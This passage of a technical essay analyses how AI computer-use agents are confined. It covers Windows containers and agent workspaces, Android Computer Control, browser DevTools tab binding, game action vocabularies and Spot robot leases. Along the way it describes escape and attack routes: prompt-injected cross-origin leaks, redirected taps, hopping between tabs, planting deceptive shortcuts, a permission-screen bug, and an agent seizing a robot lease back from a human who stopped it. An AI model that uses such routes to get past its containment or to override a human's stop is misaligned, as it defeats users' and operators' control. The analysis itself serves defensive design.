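A developer can run MXC in three modes. Enforcement mode blocks anything the policy forbids. Learning mode does the same and records each refusal, so the developer can see what the agent needed. Permissive mode records the same attempts but allows them unless the system's other protections block them, so the MXC policy would not confine a product shipped in this mode by mistake. These records are available only for process containers on Windows.

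Several other parts were unfinished at the October release. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) lists the identity controls that distinguish an agent's activity from an employee's, and the policies companies would set through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. Clubic reports that micro-virtual machines remained experimental. These are meant to isolate risky code more strongly than a process container while using less memory and time than a full virtual machine. Microsoft wants them because language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

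MXC protects only the work that an application puts into a container. OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot supported it at release, while support in Claude Code was still to come. A product that supports MXC may still run only part of its agent in a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* gives the example of a coding agent that runs in the user's own session and can run its tool calls and generated code in containers. If the part of an agent outside the container can call SendInput, its clicks still reach the user's desktop.

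The evidence that these boundaries hold comes from Microsoft's descriptions and press reports based on them, not from independent tests. Microsoft promised in June to correct the overly permissive policies before general release, but a release alone wouldn't show that the corrections work. A useful independent test would start a program in an agent session and have it try to list the user's windows, send them input, read the user's clipboard and connect to helper programs in the user's session. It would then repeat the attempts after the user locked the PC, reconnected through Remote Desktop and restarted the agent, because each of these actions changes the active desktop.

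### Moving the agent to a cloud PC

Windows 365 for Agents, generally available since mid-2026, runs the agent's session on a virtual Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, so the agent's input can't reach windows on the user's own computer. Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes machines that agents obtain on demand, each with an identity that the company manages.

In the arrangement Microsoft describes, an agent checks out a cloud PC for a task and returns it for reuse. The separation between tasks depends on how thoroughly the service resets the machine. If a browser login or a downloaded file survived, the next agent could use it. The cloud PC also doesn't limit what the agent can do in a company account once it has logged in.

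### What remains open inside the session

A separate session confines the agent to a group of programs, but SendInput works the same way inside it, so a click meant for one of those programs can still land in another.

By default, an application in the agent workspace can use every program installed for all users of the PC. Windows includes command-line programs, so an agent with unrestricted keyboard input can probably open one. That program would run with the agent account's permissions, not the user's, so it couldn't make changes that need an administrator, but it could still reach the internet and any shared files. Microsoft suggests installing programs only for particular users or agents to limit which ones an agent can use.

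Shared folders give the agent an indirect way back to the user's session, as they do with a container. Access to the six folders includes write permission, and one of them is Desktop, whose contents appear on the user's screen. An agent misled by a hostile document could save a shortcut there with the name and icon of a familiar file, and the user might open it.

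## Android Computer Control: a virtual display with its own input devices

Until recently, an AI agent on an Android phone had to work on the screen the user was looking at. Google's Computer Control gives the agent a virtual display with its own touchscreen and keyboard. The apps on that display are the ones the user has installed, with the user's logins and data, whereas Microsoft's agent workspace gives the agent a separate account.

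### Acting on whatever is on the screen

Agents first operated Android through two features that Google had built for other purposes. One is the accessibility service, an app such as a screen reader that the user turns on in the phone's settings. It can operate controls by name, as on a Mac. It can also send a touch to screen coordinates, and Android delivers that touch to whatever app is there. The user approves the service as a whole, so an agent with this access can operate nearly any app.

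The Android Debug Bridge connects a phone to a developer's computer. Once the user has enabled debugging and trusted the computer, a harness can run commands on the phone, such as "input tap 500 350", which specifies a point on the screen but not an app. The bridge also provides a shell that can install apps and grant them permissions, so an agent that can send it any command has far more control over the phone than a touchscreen would give it.

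By default, both interfaces send touches to the user's own screen, so Qian and colleagues could redirect an agent's tap by bringing another app to the front while the model was working. Newer versions let the caller choose a display, but the caller can choose a different one on the next call, just as it can change the process ID on a Mac.

### A session from request to close

Computer Control builds on Android's virtual devices, which Google introduced in Android 13 so that a phone could show its apps on another device, such as a tablet. The Android Open Source Project's *Companion app streaming* describes a virtual display that is separate from the phone's visible one and takes input from the connected device. In Computer Control, an AI assistant takes the place of the person at the other device.

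Suppose the user asks the assistant to order a tea from a favourite cafe. Google's guide, Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, describes most of the steps, and Android's source code fills in the rest:

1. The assistant requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will use one after another.
2. Android shows a dialog asking whether the assistant may automate those apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android creates a virtual device with a display, a touchscreen, a keyboard and a direction pad.
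4. The assistant launches the cafe's app on that display, takes a screenshot, chooses an action, and sends a tap, a swipe or some text. It repeats this until the order is ready.
5. The assistant can hand control to the user, for example to confirm the payment. The user can also take over at any time.
6. The assistant closes the session, and Android closes the virtual device.

Few apps can make the request in the first step. The assistant needs the privileged permission ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which Android Authority reports is available only to apps signed with a certificate that the operating system already lists. The assistant must also be the phone's current assistant app, according to Android Developers' *VirtualDeviceManager*. Under the same reference, phones must check the assistant against a list of permitted agents, and each target app against lists of permitted and forbidden targets.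 A manufacturer may change the target lists only in ways that leave fewer apps open to automation.

The phone must be unlocked when the session starts. However, the assistant can request a display that stays unlocked, which would let the agent continue a task, such as placing an order, after the user locks the phone.

Google's guide allows one session at a time, but the source code sets a limit of five. That limit appears in *Primitive enforcement of session limit*, in a public copy of the source kept by the e Foundation, which develops a version of Android. It includes a comment that developers should make the limit configurable. The analyst utzcoz still found a limit of five when reading the source in March 2026. Google may have lowered the limit since, or may set it separately on released phones, but none of these sources explains the difference. An assistant's developer should plan for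 one session. The limit matters little for confinement because each session has its own display and input devices, so a tap in one can't land in another.

The user can watch the agent through a live view, a second display that mirrors the agent's. Android Authority explains that resizing the agent's display could make an app restart and break the task, while the mirror can change size freely. The mirror also accepts touches. The assistant's app receives them and passes them on, so the cafe's app probably can't distinguish a user's confirmation in the live view from a tap by the agent. According to utzcoz, the assistant can also move the apps to the phone's own screen. A confirmation there comes from the physical touchscreen.

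### Limits built into the channel

Google put the core of the feature in the system server, the process that runs Android's main services. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server* describes the assistant as getting only a "minimal Binder interface". Binder is Android's mechanism for calls between processes. The kernel tracks which process holds each Binder reference, and a process can't forge one, so the assistant's reference to its session works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

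None of the session's input calls has a field for choosing a display. In e Foundation's *Add wrappers around the binder CC interfaces*, a call to send a touch or a key contains only the event, and the system server delivers it to the session's one display. Komsiyski's *Require unique ComputerControlSession names* shows the server creating the direction pad, keyboard and touchscreen with that display's ID already set. Whatever coordinates or keys the model outputs, the events arrive on the agent's display. The screenshot call doesn't take a display either, so the session doesn't show the agent the user's own screen.

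The agent's keystrokes can reach only what has focus on its own display. The server also sets an option that, judging by its name, stops this display from taking focus from the user's screen. If so, the user's own typing won't end up in the agent's app.

When a person types on a phone, the on-screen keyboard passes text to the current field through an input connection. Computer Control hides this keyboard on the agent's display. In the newer of the two methods utzcoz describes, the system server finds the input connection for that display and inserts the whole text at once. The older method sends the text as separate keystrokes 10 milliseconds apart, so the focus could move to another field partway through a long text. Both methods confine the text to the agent's display.

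If the assistant's process dies, Android closes the virtual device and the session ends, so a crash doesn't leave behind a display that another program could take over. But if the model misbehaves while the process is running normally, the user or the system has to stop the session.

| Part of the design | What it limits | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Session calls with no display field | Where taps, keys and screenshots apply | Missing path |
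| Input devices created for one display | Where input arrives | Missing path |
| Text through the display's input connection | Which fields can receive text | Missing path |
| Check on app launches | Which apps the assistant can start | Policy check |
| Strict activity rule | Which apps can appear on the display | Policy check |
| Block on the permission screen | Whether the agent can approve permission requests | Policy check |
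| Closure when the process dies | How long the channel exists | Removes the path |

Computer Control's architecture guarantees that the missing paths are unavailable, but only within the session. A preloaded assistant usually has other permissions and a network connection, and if its model can also use those to send messages or open apps, Computer Control doesn't limit those actions.

### Which apps may appear on the display

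When the assistant tries to launch an app, the system server compares the app's name with the list from the original request and returns an error if it isn't there. This check doesn't apply when a target app opens another app, for example after the agent taps a link, so Android needs a second rule for what may appear on the display.

Ramin, in *Implement ComputerControl Activity policy*, added three versions of this rule, which Google can switch between with flags in the code:

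| Version | Apps allowed on the display |
|---|---|
| Strict | Only the target apps |
| Relaxed | The target apps and every installed app that has no launcher entry |
| None | Everything except the permission screen |

The strict version follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion. If a target app tries to open a browser that the user didn't approve, Android blocks the browser. This will make some legitimate tasks fail, because Android apps often rely on other apps for jobs such as choosing a file or signing in. The relaxed version was probably meant to keep those supporting apps working, but it would also have let in a hostile app that had no launcher entry.

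All three versions are supposed to exclude the permission screen, where Android asks whether an app may use the camera or read contacts. Otherwise, an agent could tap Allow and give an app access that the user never approved. In the strict and relaxed versions, the code removes the permission screen from the list of allowed apps even if the assistant requested it as a target.

This is still only a policy check, which a coding mistake can defeat, and Ramin's code appears to contain one. The code removes only one copy of the permission screen's name from the list. In the relaxed version, the list could contain the name twice, once because the assistant had requested the screen and once because the screen normally has no launcher entry. Android would then allow the screen because one copy would remain. The accompanying test misses this because its made-up list of apps without launcher entries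 doesn't include the permission screen. A hostile web page couldn't exploit the mistake unless the assistant let the model choose the targets, because the assistant would have to request the permission screen as a target.

In March 2026, utzcoz found the strict and permissive versions but didn't mention the relaxed one. The source alone doesn't show which flags are enabled on a particular phone. Google's reference forbids automating any app without the user's agreement, and a phone with the permissive version would have trouble meeting that requirement.

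### The session's clipboard

An early rule in the e Foundation's copy of the Android source denied apps on a virtual device any access to the clipboard. Sargent's *VirtualDevice clipboard support* then gave each virtual device its own clipboard storage. This change was off by default at first, and the old block applied while it was off. Android 14 added support for a clipboard on the virtual device, and Android 15 added an option to share one clipboard between the phone and the virtual device. When sharing is off, the two clipboards are isolated, according to the Android Open Source Project's *VirtualDeviceManager Demo Apps*.

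The Computer Control code in Ramin's change doesn't turn on clipboard sharing. When it creates the virtual device, it changes only the setting for the phone's list of recent apps. The agent's display should therefore have a separate clipboard, though this is an inference from the default, which a later version could change. If the clipboard is separate, the session avoids the leaks that a shared one allows in both directions.

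The clipboard belongs to the virtual device, so the target apps in one session presumably share it. If the agent copies an account number from a banking app, a shopping app in the same session may be able to read it.

### Would a redirected tap still work?

The answers below come from reasoning about the design and not from an experiment.

In the attack by Qian and colleagues, an agent decides to tap the point (60, 200) in an approved note-taking app, but while the model is working, a hostile app brings a shopping app to the front of the user's screen. With Computer Control, the note-taking app runs on the agent's virtual display, and the tap goes through a touchscreen that belongs to that display. The note-taking app is still in front there, so the change on the user's screen has no effect. An incoming call shouldn't affect the tap either if Android shows the call on the phone's own screen.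 If the hostile app managed to open the shopping app on the agent's display instead, the strict rule would block it, unless the shopping app was one of the targets.

Suppose the user has approved both apps for the same session, and the note-taking app opens the shopping app during the gap, because of a delayed link or a hostile developer. The strict rule allows this because both apps are on the list. The apps share the display and its touchscreen, and the tap at (60, 200) contains no app name, so it lands in the shopping app and may press Purchase. Computer Control therefore prevents the agent's input from being redirected to the user's screen, but not from one approved app to another on the agent's display.

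In a session with n apps, there are n(n − 1) ways for a tap meant for one app to land in another, which is none for one app, 2 for two apps and 30 for the maximum of six. An assistant that needs only the cafe's app should therefore request only that one. Google could close the remaining gap by adding the expected app's name to each tap and having the system server refuse the tap if a different app is in front. The server would have to check and deliver each tap in one step, for the same reasons as in browsers.

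utzcoz describes a warning with two buttons, Wait and Stop. Wait cancels the launch, and Stop closes the virtual device. According to utzcoz, the warning appears when an agent launches another app, but the buttons make more sense if it appears when the user opens an app that the agent is already using. If the user chooses Stop, the agent's next tap has no display to go to, so the channel fails closed.

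The user can also cause the agent to tap the wrong button by changing the page in the live view while the model is still working from an older screenshot. The assistant therefore has to stop sending actions when the user takes over.

Android signals the assistant when the display should have settled: 2 seconds after a tap or text entry, 2.5 seconds after a swipe, and 3 seconds after an app launch. These delays are fixed and restart with each new action. They make the agent less likely to take a screenshot of a half-loaded page, but they can't detect an advertisement that loads while the model is choosing its next tap, because the system doesn't check the screen's contents.

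### What the user's approval leaves open

Google's reference requires the user's consent for each combination of assistant and target app. This is closer to the Mac's Apple Events permission, which specifies a sender and a receiver, than to its Accessibility permission. The user can approve one session or all future ones. In the version that utzcoz read, however, "Always Allow" appears to set a single permission for the assistant, without recording which apps the dialog listed. If so, a user who approved the cafe's app would also have approved a banking app that the assistant requested later. A phone that follows the reference has to record consent for each app.

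The approval doesn't restrict the agent to a task or set a spending limit. An agent with access to the cafe's app can order any number of teas, change the delivery address, or read past orders. If the app has a saved card, the agent may be able to pay with it. The session has no separate call for payments, so the system server can't distinguish a tap on Buy from a tap on a photograph.

Google expects assistants to be careful with purchases. In the announcement that utzcoz quotes, users get an alert before sensitive tasks such as buying something, and the guide suggests handing over control so the user can confirm a transaction. But the assistant decides when to do this. If it relies on the model to recognise a payment page, a misleading page could prevent the handover, and the session would still deliver the tap.

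The target app can provide a stronger check. It could require a fingerprint before each payment, and the agent can't supply one through a touchscreen, keyboard or direction pad. A PIN would protect less, since an agent that had seen it could type it. Android also lets developers mark individual screens as unsuitable for virtual devices, according to the Android Open Source Project. If Computer Control respects that setting, a shopping app could let agents fill a basket but keep them off the payment page. The operating system would enforce that limit, so it wouldn't depend on the agent's judgement.

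Apps can also offer named functions to agents through another Android feature, AppFunctions, so that agents don't need to use the screen. An agent that calls a function to reorder last week's groceries needs no access to the app's account settings. This is much closer to least privilege, but the app's developer has to write the functions, whereas Computer Control works with unmodified apps.

An agent using Computer Control also works on the user's real data rather than in a disposable container, so closing the session doesn't restore a deleted note or cancel an order.

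### Which phones have it

*Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission* (Pal, 2025) shows that Google's developers were already writing code for the Computer Control permission in May 2025. Google announced an early preview in February 2026 for the Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones. The feature's library is in the Android 17 release branch of the Android Open Source Project, but the feature works on a phone only if the manufacturer preloads the library and a supporting system app, enables virtual devices, and allows apps to run on secondary displays.

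Independent developers can't get the permission by asking the user for it. Unless a manufacturer preloads their agent and it becomes the phone's assistant, they still have to use an accessibility service or the debugging bridge. The open-source agents that Qian and colleagues attacked are in this position, so Computer Control doesn't protect the people who use them, even on phones that have it.

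## Actions delivered inside one program: browser tabs and games

Android's virtual display has its own input devices, but the operating system still delivers the events. Some programs accept actions directly, without operating-system events. A browser can accept a click addressed to one of its tabs, and a modified game can accept a command to walk forward. Such an action has no position on the user's screen and doesn't depend on keyboard focus, so it can't go to a mail window that opens unexpectedly.

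### A click sent to one tab

Programmers inspect and debug web pages with Chrome's developer tools, which communicate with the browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. Other software can use the same protocol, and many browser agents do. Following Google's *Chrome DevTools Protocol*, a harness could click a Save button like this:

1. It starts Chrome with a debugging port and requests a list of targets. Each entry gives a page's title, its web address, an ID and a separate connection address.
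2. It connects to the address of the page it wants. Alternatively, it connects to the browser as a whole and attaches to the page by ID. According to the target commands in Chromium (2017), this returns a session ID, which the harness can then include in each command.
3. It asks for a screenshot of the page.
4. It sends a mouse press and a mouse release at the point (100, 50).

In the input definitions in Chromium (2017), the mouse command takes a point measured from the top-left corner of the viewport, the visible area of the page. It has no field for a window or a screen position. Key events also go to the page, and another command inserts text without key presses.

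The harness never adds a window's corner, but it may still have to correct for scale. The protocol counts in CSS pixels, the units that web pages use for layout, while a screenshot can contain more pixels than that. One of Google's examples makes Chrome imitate a phone screen of 412 by 732 CSS pixels, with 2.625 screen pixels to each CSS pixel. If the model chooses (525, 1050) in a full-resolution screenshot, the harness has to send

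(525 / 2.625, 1050 / 2.625) = (200, 400).

A harness that forgets to divide will miss the button, but it can't hit another program.

Puppeteer, a library for controlling browsers, distinguishes *trusted* events, which normally come from a person's mouse or keyboard, from *untrusted* events, which scripts create. A page can tell them apart by reading a flag called isTrusted. Puppeteer's own input events are trusted, so a shop can't use the flag to check that a customer pressed Buy in person. Chrome's developers maintain this way of sending clicks, whereas Cua Driver relied on undocumented parts of macOS to get Chrome to accept background clicks.

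The tab-session code in Chromium (2022) detaches every session on a tab when the tab closes, so the channel fails closed. But the session survives when the tab moves to another site, because the ID belongs to the tab. A channel opened for a GitLab issue stays open if a link takes the tab to a web shop. Chromium rechecks whether the session may access the new page and detaches it if not, but the check is not based on the agent's task.

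A tab can also hold pages from several sites at once. Advertisements and payment forms often sit in an *iframe*, a page embedded in another page. The click's coordinates refer to the whole viewport, so a misplaced click can land on an advertisement.

### Naming the page in every command

WebDriver BiDi is a newer protocol for controlling browsers from different vendors. In the W3C's draft standard, *WebDriver BiDi* (2024), the input command has a required field for the *browsing context*, meaning the tab or frame that should receive the actions.

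MDN's *input.performActions command* gives the example of clicking an element while holding Shift. The harness first asks the browser for the context's ID and an ID for the element. It then sends one command that contains a keyboard sequence and a pointer sequence, which the browser runs in parallel:

| Step | Keyboard | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Press Shift | Move to the element over 300 milliseconds |
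| 2 | Wait | Press the button |
| 3 | Release Shift | Release the button |

The pointer moves to the element, with an offset of (0, 0), so the browser works out the position when it runs the command. If the context no longer exists, the browser returns a "no such frame" error instead of choosing another tab.

The original WebDriver protocol sends clicks to the session's current window, and a separate command changes which window is current. If one part of a harness switches windows just before another part sends a click, the click goes to the wrong page. Naming the context in each command avoids this. In *Implement the input.performActions command*, a task for the WebKit browser engine, Moura (2025) identifies the context field as the main difference from the older protocol.

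The field routes the action but doesn't confine the agent, because the next command can name a different context. A process ID on a Mac has the same limitation. In Firefox, the command also doesn't cover the browser's own interface, such as its menus. In *Support “input.performActions” for browsing contexts in the parent process*, jdescottes asks Mozilla to add that coverage. The request was still open in April 2026, and granting it would remove a limit that a developer might have been relying on.

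### From one tab to all the others

A DevTools connection to one tab can usually reach the others. The target-handling code in Chromium (2016) has three levels of access:

| Level | Other tabs | The browser as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | The client can list them and attach to them | The client can create separate browser contexts and attach to the browser itself |
| Regular | The client can list them and attach to them | Chromium refuses these commands |
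| Auto-attach only | Chromium refuses to list them or attach by ID | Chromium refuses these commands |

When a client attaches to a single tab, Chromium gives it regular access if it is trusted and the most restricted level if it is not. The browser-session code in Chromium (2014) refuses untrusted clients. Google's debugging port offers a browser-wide connection to any client that connects, so Chromium must treat those clients as trusted. An agent that holds the raw connection to a spreadsheet tab can therefore request the list of tabs, find the user's mail and attach to it.

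Browser extensions can also send DevTools commands through an interface called chrome.debugger. Google withholds some groups of commands from extensions for security reasons, but the permitted groups include those for input, targets, storage and running scripts.

To confine an agent to one tab, a broker has to keep the connection to itself and offer the agent only a few operations, such as taking a screenshot, clicking and typing, none of which has a field for a target tab. The broker mustn't offer a general command for running scripts in the page, since a script can read the page's contents and make requests as the logged-in user.

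### What a logged-in browser brings with it

A website identifies a logged-in user by a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request. Someone who copies the right cookie can often use the account from another computer, long after the agent's session has ended. A debugging connection that exposes cookies therefore grants more access than the ability to click on the user's behalf.

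How an agent gets its browser determines which cookies it starts with. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements. An agent that runs as a browser extension has access to the user's tabs and logged-in sessions. One that starts a fresh browser on the user's computer has no saved logins but can still access the file system. One in a remote sandbox starts with neither the user's logins nor access to the user's file system, though some products let the user log in there and keep that login for later sessions.

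The harness can also use the DevTools Protocol to create a browser context with its own cookies, like an incognito window, and have Chrome delete the context when the harness disconnects. The separate cookies keep the user's logins out of the agent's pages, but a trusted client can still attach to a tab outside the context because Chromium looks up the requested ID among all targets.

Cua's *Drive a browser* describes browser tools that combine several of these protections. The agent first chooses a native window, and the driver returns an ID for that window and one for each tab. The driver changes nothing unless the window exactly matches the browser connection. If two tabs' titles make it unclear which tab is active, the agent must choose explicitly.

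As with the controls of other programs, the agent picks an element from the driver's latest snapshot, and the driver rejects outdated references. Navigating to another page or reconnecting makes every reference outdated. The driver also rejects a trusted click if the element is covered or off screen. The agent may ask for a scripted click instead, which stays in the background, but the driver can't verify its effect. The driver never switches to a scripted click on its own, and it never brings the browser forward to make a call succeed.

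These tools work only in browsers and applications built on Chromium. For others, including Safari and Firefox, they return an error saying that no browser route is available. This refusal prevents the driver from clicking somewhere it can't identify, but Cua directs agents to use its accessibility and pixel actions in those browsers instead. Those actions address a native window and don't have the same tab binding, so an operator who depends on that binding has to disable them.

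By default, an agent that needs a browser can get a new profile, which Cua deletes when the session ends. Using the person's own Chrome or Edge profile requires a grant when the driver starts, or authorisation from the manifest or the host application. The agent can't supply the grant through a tool call. Once the driver has permission, it opens Chrome's debugging settings page and switches on the connection without the person's help.

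The grant expires after 30 minutes without use, or after eight hours even if it is in use. But ending the session doesn't turn off debugging in Chrome. Cua warns that other programs running under the same account can reach an open connection, because accepting only local connections doesn't identify who is connecting. To prevent this, the user has to turn debugging off by hand.

### Limits by web origin

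Cua's manifest can also list the *origins* where the agent may act. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port at the start of a web address, such as https://app.example.com. If the tab moves to an origin that isn't listed, the driver pauses all changes to the page. The operator writes the list before the model sees any web content.

A browser's *same-origin policy* prevents a script on one site from reading a bank's page in another tab, or even in an iframe on the same page. An agent can work around this rule because it reads pages and fills in forms much as a person does.

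Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents. In their attack, the user asks the agent to summarize a hostile page that contains an iframe from a sensitive site. Hidden instructions tell the agent to include the iframe's contents and enter the summary in a form, which sends it to the attacker. They demonstrated the complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas. The attack requires the sensitive site to let other pages embed it and to keep the user logged in inside the iframe, which many sites don't.

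Google had announced a defence against this kind of leak in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task, *read-only* and *read-writable*. The agent can read pages from both sets, but can click and type only on those in the read-writable set. The browser can withhold everything else from the model, including an iframe whose origin is in neither set.

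Suppose the agent collects ingredients from four recipe sites and orders them from one shop. If all five origins are read-writable, information can flow from one site to another in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. If the recipe sites are read-only, it can flow in only four, from each recipe site to the shop. A hostile comment under a recipe could still affect the order, but it couldn't make the agent post the user's address on a recipe site.

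The weak point is how an origin gets into a set. A separate model, a variant of what Google calls the User Alignment Critic, judges whether a new origin is relevant to the task. It doesn't see unfiltered web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly, but it can still make mistakes. The browser then enforces whatever the model has approved. The design is a policy check by the definitions used here, because the agent can reach any site the model approves, though Parker calls it an architectural limit. Chrome adds a firmer check by asking the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites.

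The first version also tracked only the read-writable set, and Parker gave no date for adding the read-only set included in the design. In tests from January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for a cross-origin attack if a prompt injection succeeded. They didn't complete an attack on Chrome, so the result doesn't measure how well its other defences work. Google Cloud now presents auto browse, Chrome's task automation, to companies, whose own access rules apply to employees signed in to Chrome. Those rules don't establish that the read-only set is in use, so a company that needs the two sets kept separate should test for it.

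### Games with a fixed set of actions

Game researchers have gone further and removed general input. Project Malmo, which Microsoft researchers released in 2016, is a modification, or mod, for the game Minecraft. The experimenter writes a mission file that specifies which kinds of command the agent may use. The agent's program sends short messages such as "move 1" or "jump 1" to the mod over a network connection.

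The mod runs inside Minecraft. When the game checks whether the walk-forward key is down, the mod supplies the answer, so the agent doesn't need to send a key event to the operating system. The person at the computer can type in another window without moving the character.

This is a *closed action vocabulary*, meaning the interface accepts only the actions on its list. If the model outputs "open a terminal", nothing happens because no command corresponds to it.

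A short list of allowed commands can still leave an agent with few limits if one of the commands accepts any text. Malmo missions, for example, can include a chat command that does. In Minecraft, a chat message that starts with a slash can be an instruction to the game server, and a player with sufficient rights can use such messages to change the world or other players.

MineRL, a 2019 set of Minecraft tasks and recorded human play, was built on Malmo. In its early tasks, an agent set a few controls at each step, such as forward, jump, attack and the camera angle. It could also craft an item by choosing from a list. Version 1.0 removed the crafting shortcuts, so the agent has to open the inventory and move the cursor over the items as a player would.

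The newer interface looks much more like a keyboard and mouse, but its actions still go through the game. "Inventory" operates the inventory control in Minecraft, and the agent can't press the same key in another program. A game can therefore offer nearly all the controls a person has and still confine the agent's actions, without restricting it to high-level commands like "craft a table".

### Agents built for any game

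A mod has to be written for each game. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, avoids this by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal data. That description doesn't specify where the actions enter the system. A key press could go through a virtual device, to the whole session, or over a connection to one game. Input sent to the whole session could reach other programs on an ordinary desktop, but not if the game runs alone on a separate machine.

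NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators trained the NitroGen model on about 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. It outputs button presses and stick positions, which an emulated game controller passes to an unmodified game. The model can use only these inputs, which are defined by the controller rather than by the game.

Limiting an agent to a game controller removes most of the danger of a keyboard, because a controller has no letter keys and a spreadsheet or mail program normally ignores it. But on Windows, the widely used XInput interface lets any program read a controller's buttons, whether or not its window is in front. If two games are open, each game's code determines whether it responds. Steam, a popular program for buying and launching games, can also translate a controller's sticks and buttons into mouse movements and key presses on the desktop. The agent could then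 do much of what it could with a mouse and keyboard.

| System | What the agent can send | Where it enters | What the game must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Malmo | Commands that the mission permits | A mod inside the game | A mod |
| MineRL | A fixed set of game controls | The modified game | A modified version |
| NitroGen | Controller buttons and sticks | An emulated controller | Ordinary controller support |
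| SIMA 2 | Keyboard and mouse actions | Depends on how the operator connects it | Ordinary keyboard and mouse support |

### Looking at and acting on the same surface

A *render target* is the surface a program draws to. For an ordinary window, this is usually an image in memory that the compositor later combines with the other windows. A program can also draw to an image that never appears on a screen. Malmo takes its pictures from the game's own rendered frame, at a size set in the mission file. A mail notification on the user's desktop therefore doesn't appear in the pictures the model receives, even if it covers the game.

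Input can use the same surface if the program accepts only points inside its frame and determines which of its own controls is at each point, so that nothing in the exchange refers to the desktop. Chrome works similarly when a harness requests the screenshot and sends the click through the same page session.

Even with a shared surface, the picture can be out of date by the time the agent acts unless the program waits. MineRL advances Minecraft by one tick, a twentieth of a second of game time, each time the agent acts. If the game kept running, the average gap of 6.51 seconds that Xu measured would leave the agent about 130 ticks behind. In MineRL, the agent acts on the state it last observed, so the race that Jiang and colleagues described can't occur.

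NitroGen achieves a similar pause in commercial games by intercepting the clock that the game reads. This works for a game running on one machine, but an online multiplayer game can't stop for six seconds whenever one player is thinking.

Websites have the same problem. When Chromium runs without visible windows, an experimental option lets the controlling program decide when a tab draws its next frame. This can freeze the picture, but a shop's server can still change a price or sell the last ticket.

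### The price of the program's cooperation

A closed vocabulary of commands inside the target gives the clearest guarantee of any software design so far, because an engineer can read the list and know what the model can request. With a window or a virtual display, the engineer has to consider every control the program might show.

The guarantee depends on code that somebody has to write for that program and update when the program changes. A mod also runs with the game's permissions, which on a personal computer often include access to the user's files. If the mod has a flaw in how it reads commands, the agent may be able to take actions that aren't on the list. Malmo accepts commands over a network connection, so the operator also has to keep other programs from connecting.

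Most office software has no such interface. Android's AppFunctions would spread the work of writing them among app developers, but an agent that needs six apps would need all six developers to take part. General keyboard and mouse control works immediately, even with programs whose developers never planned for agents, which is why SIMA 2 uses it.

Browsers offer a compromise, because support in one program covers millions of websites. A broker can bind an agent to a tab without any changes to the site open in it. But the broker can't derive a short list of safe actions from the page, where a click may save a draft or transfer money. Developers who want a narrower limit on their site have to provide it, for example with a function that adds an item to a basket but can't make a payment.

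## Robots: command leases, safety controllers and authenticated topics

Restricting an agent to one game or one browser tab limits which program it can affect. A robot also needs limits on its movement, because a command sent to the right motor can still hurt somebody by moving it too fast or too far. Robot makers therefore control who may command each actuator and separately limit what any command can make it do.

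### One owner for each part of the robot

Spot is a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics that can carry an arm with a gripper. Several programs may be connected to it at once, such as an operator's tablet app, an inspection program and an AI agent. According to Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024), everyone who operates the robot needs an account. This keeps strangers from driving it but doesn't determine which of two legitimate programs controls the robot.

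Spot uses a *lease* to give one program the right to command the robot or part of it. Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* describes a tree of resources in which the body represents the whole robot and divides into the arm, the gripper and mobility (the legs). Each resource has only one owner at a time, and whoever owns the body owns everything below it. An agent that holds a lease on only the arm can't make Spot walk.

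A program uses a lease as follows:

1. It requests the lease, which Spot grants if the resource has no owner.
2. It keeps sending a signal that it is still there. If the signals stop for long enough, Spot marks the lease as stale, and another program can acquire it.
3. It attaches a version of the lease to every command.
4. It returns the lease when it has finished.

Each lease contains a sequence of numbers, and the lease with the higher first number takes precedence. Suppose the tablet holds lease [5] and an agent's program then takes over with [6]. The program delegates control to Spot's navigation service with the sub-lease [6, 1], and that service delegates to the leg-movement service with [6, 1, 1]. If the tablet now sends a walking command with its old lease, Spot compares 5 with 6 and refuses. Spot also refuses commands sent without a lease or with a lease for the wrong resource.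 The error gives the reason for the refusal and the current owner.

A program can also forcibly take a lease from its current owner. Boston Dynamics advises that only a person who knows what they are interrupting should do this. The interface doesn't enforce this, and DroneDeploy's software for operating Spot has an "acquire" command that takes the lease even if another program owns it. If a model can call such a command, it can take the robot back from the person who has just stopped it. A broker would have to withhold the forced takeover from the agent. It would also have to keep the lease on the legs itself, because an agent with an arm lease could otherwise request the legs whenever they had no owner.

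A lease resembles Hardy's capability because it accompanies each command and carries authority over a named resource, but it may be forgeable. The documentation describes checks that compare numbers and doesn't mention a signature, and the error message for a refused command includes the newest lease, so a hostile program with a valid account could perhaps construct a lease that passes. Boston Dynamics describes the purpose of leases as preventing accidental commands from disturbing the owner's work. Leases don't restrict observation, so programs can read Spot's cameras without one.

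### When the controlling program goes silent

A stale lease lets another program take over the robot, but it doesn't alone make the robot stop. If the first program reconnects before another takes over, its lease becomes valid again. To make the robot stop if a program crashes, Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* recommends sending short-lived commands and continually repeating them. If a program crashes after sending Spot a one-second walk command, Spot walks for at most one more second.

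A separate emergency-stop service can turn off the motors. Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains that an operator first lists the programs that must stay in contact, called endpoints, and sets a timeout for each. Each endpoint then checks in repeatedly by taking a number Spot sends it and returning it with every binary digit flipped, so 1011 becomes 0100. A wrong answer doesn't reset the timer.

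The motors can have power only while every endpoint is registered, has checked in within its timeout and is not requesting a stop. An endpoint can request an immediate power cut, which makes a walking robot drop, or a gentler stop in which Spot tries to sit down before losing power. Changing the list of endpoints while Spot is standing also cuts the power abruptly.

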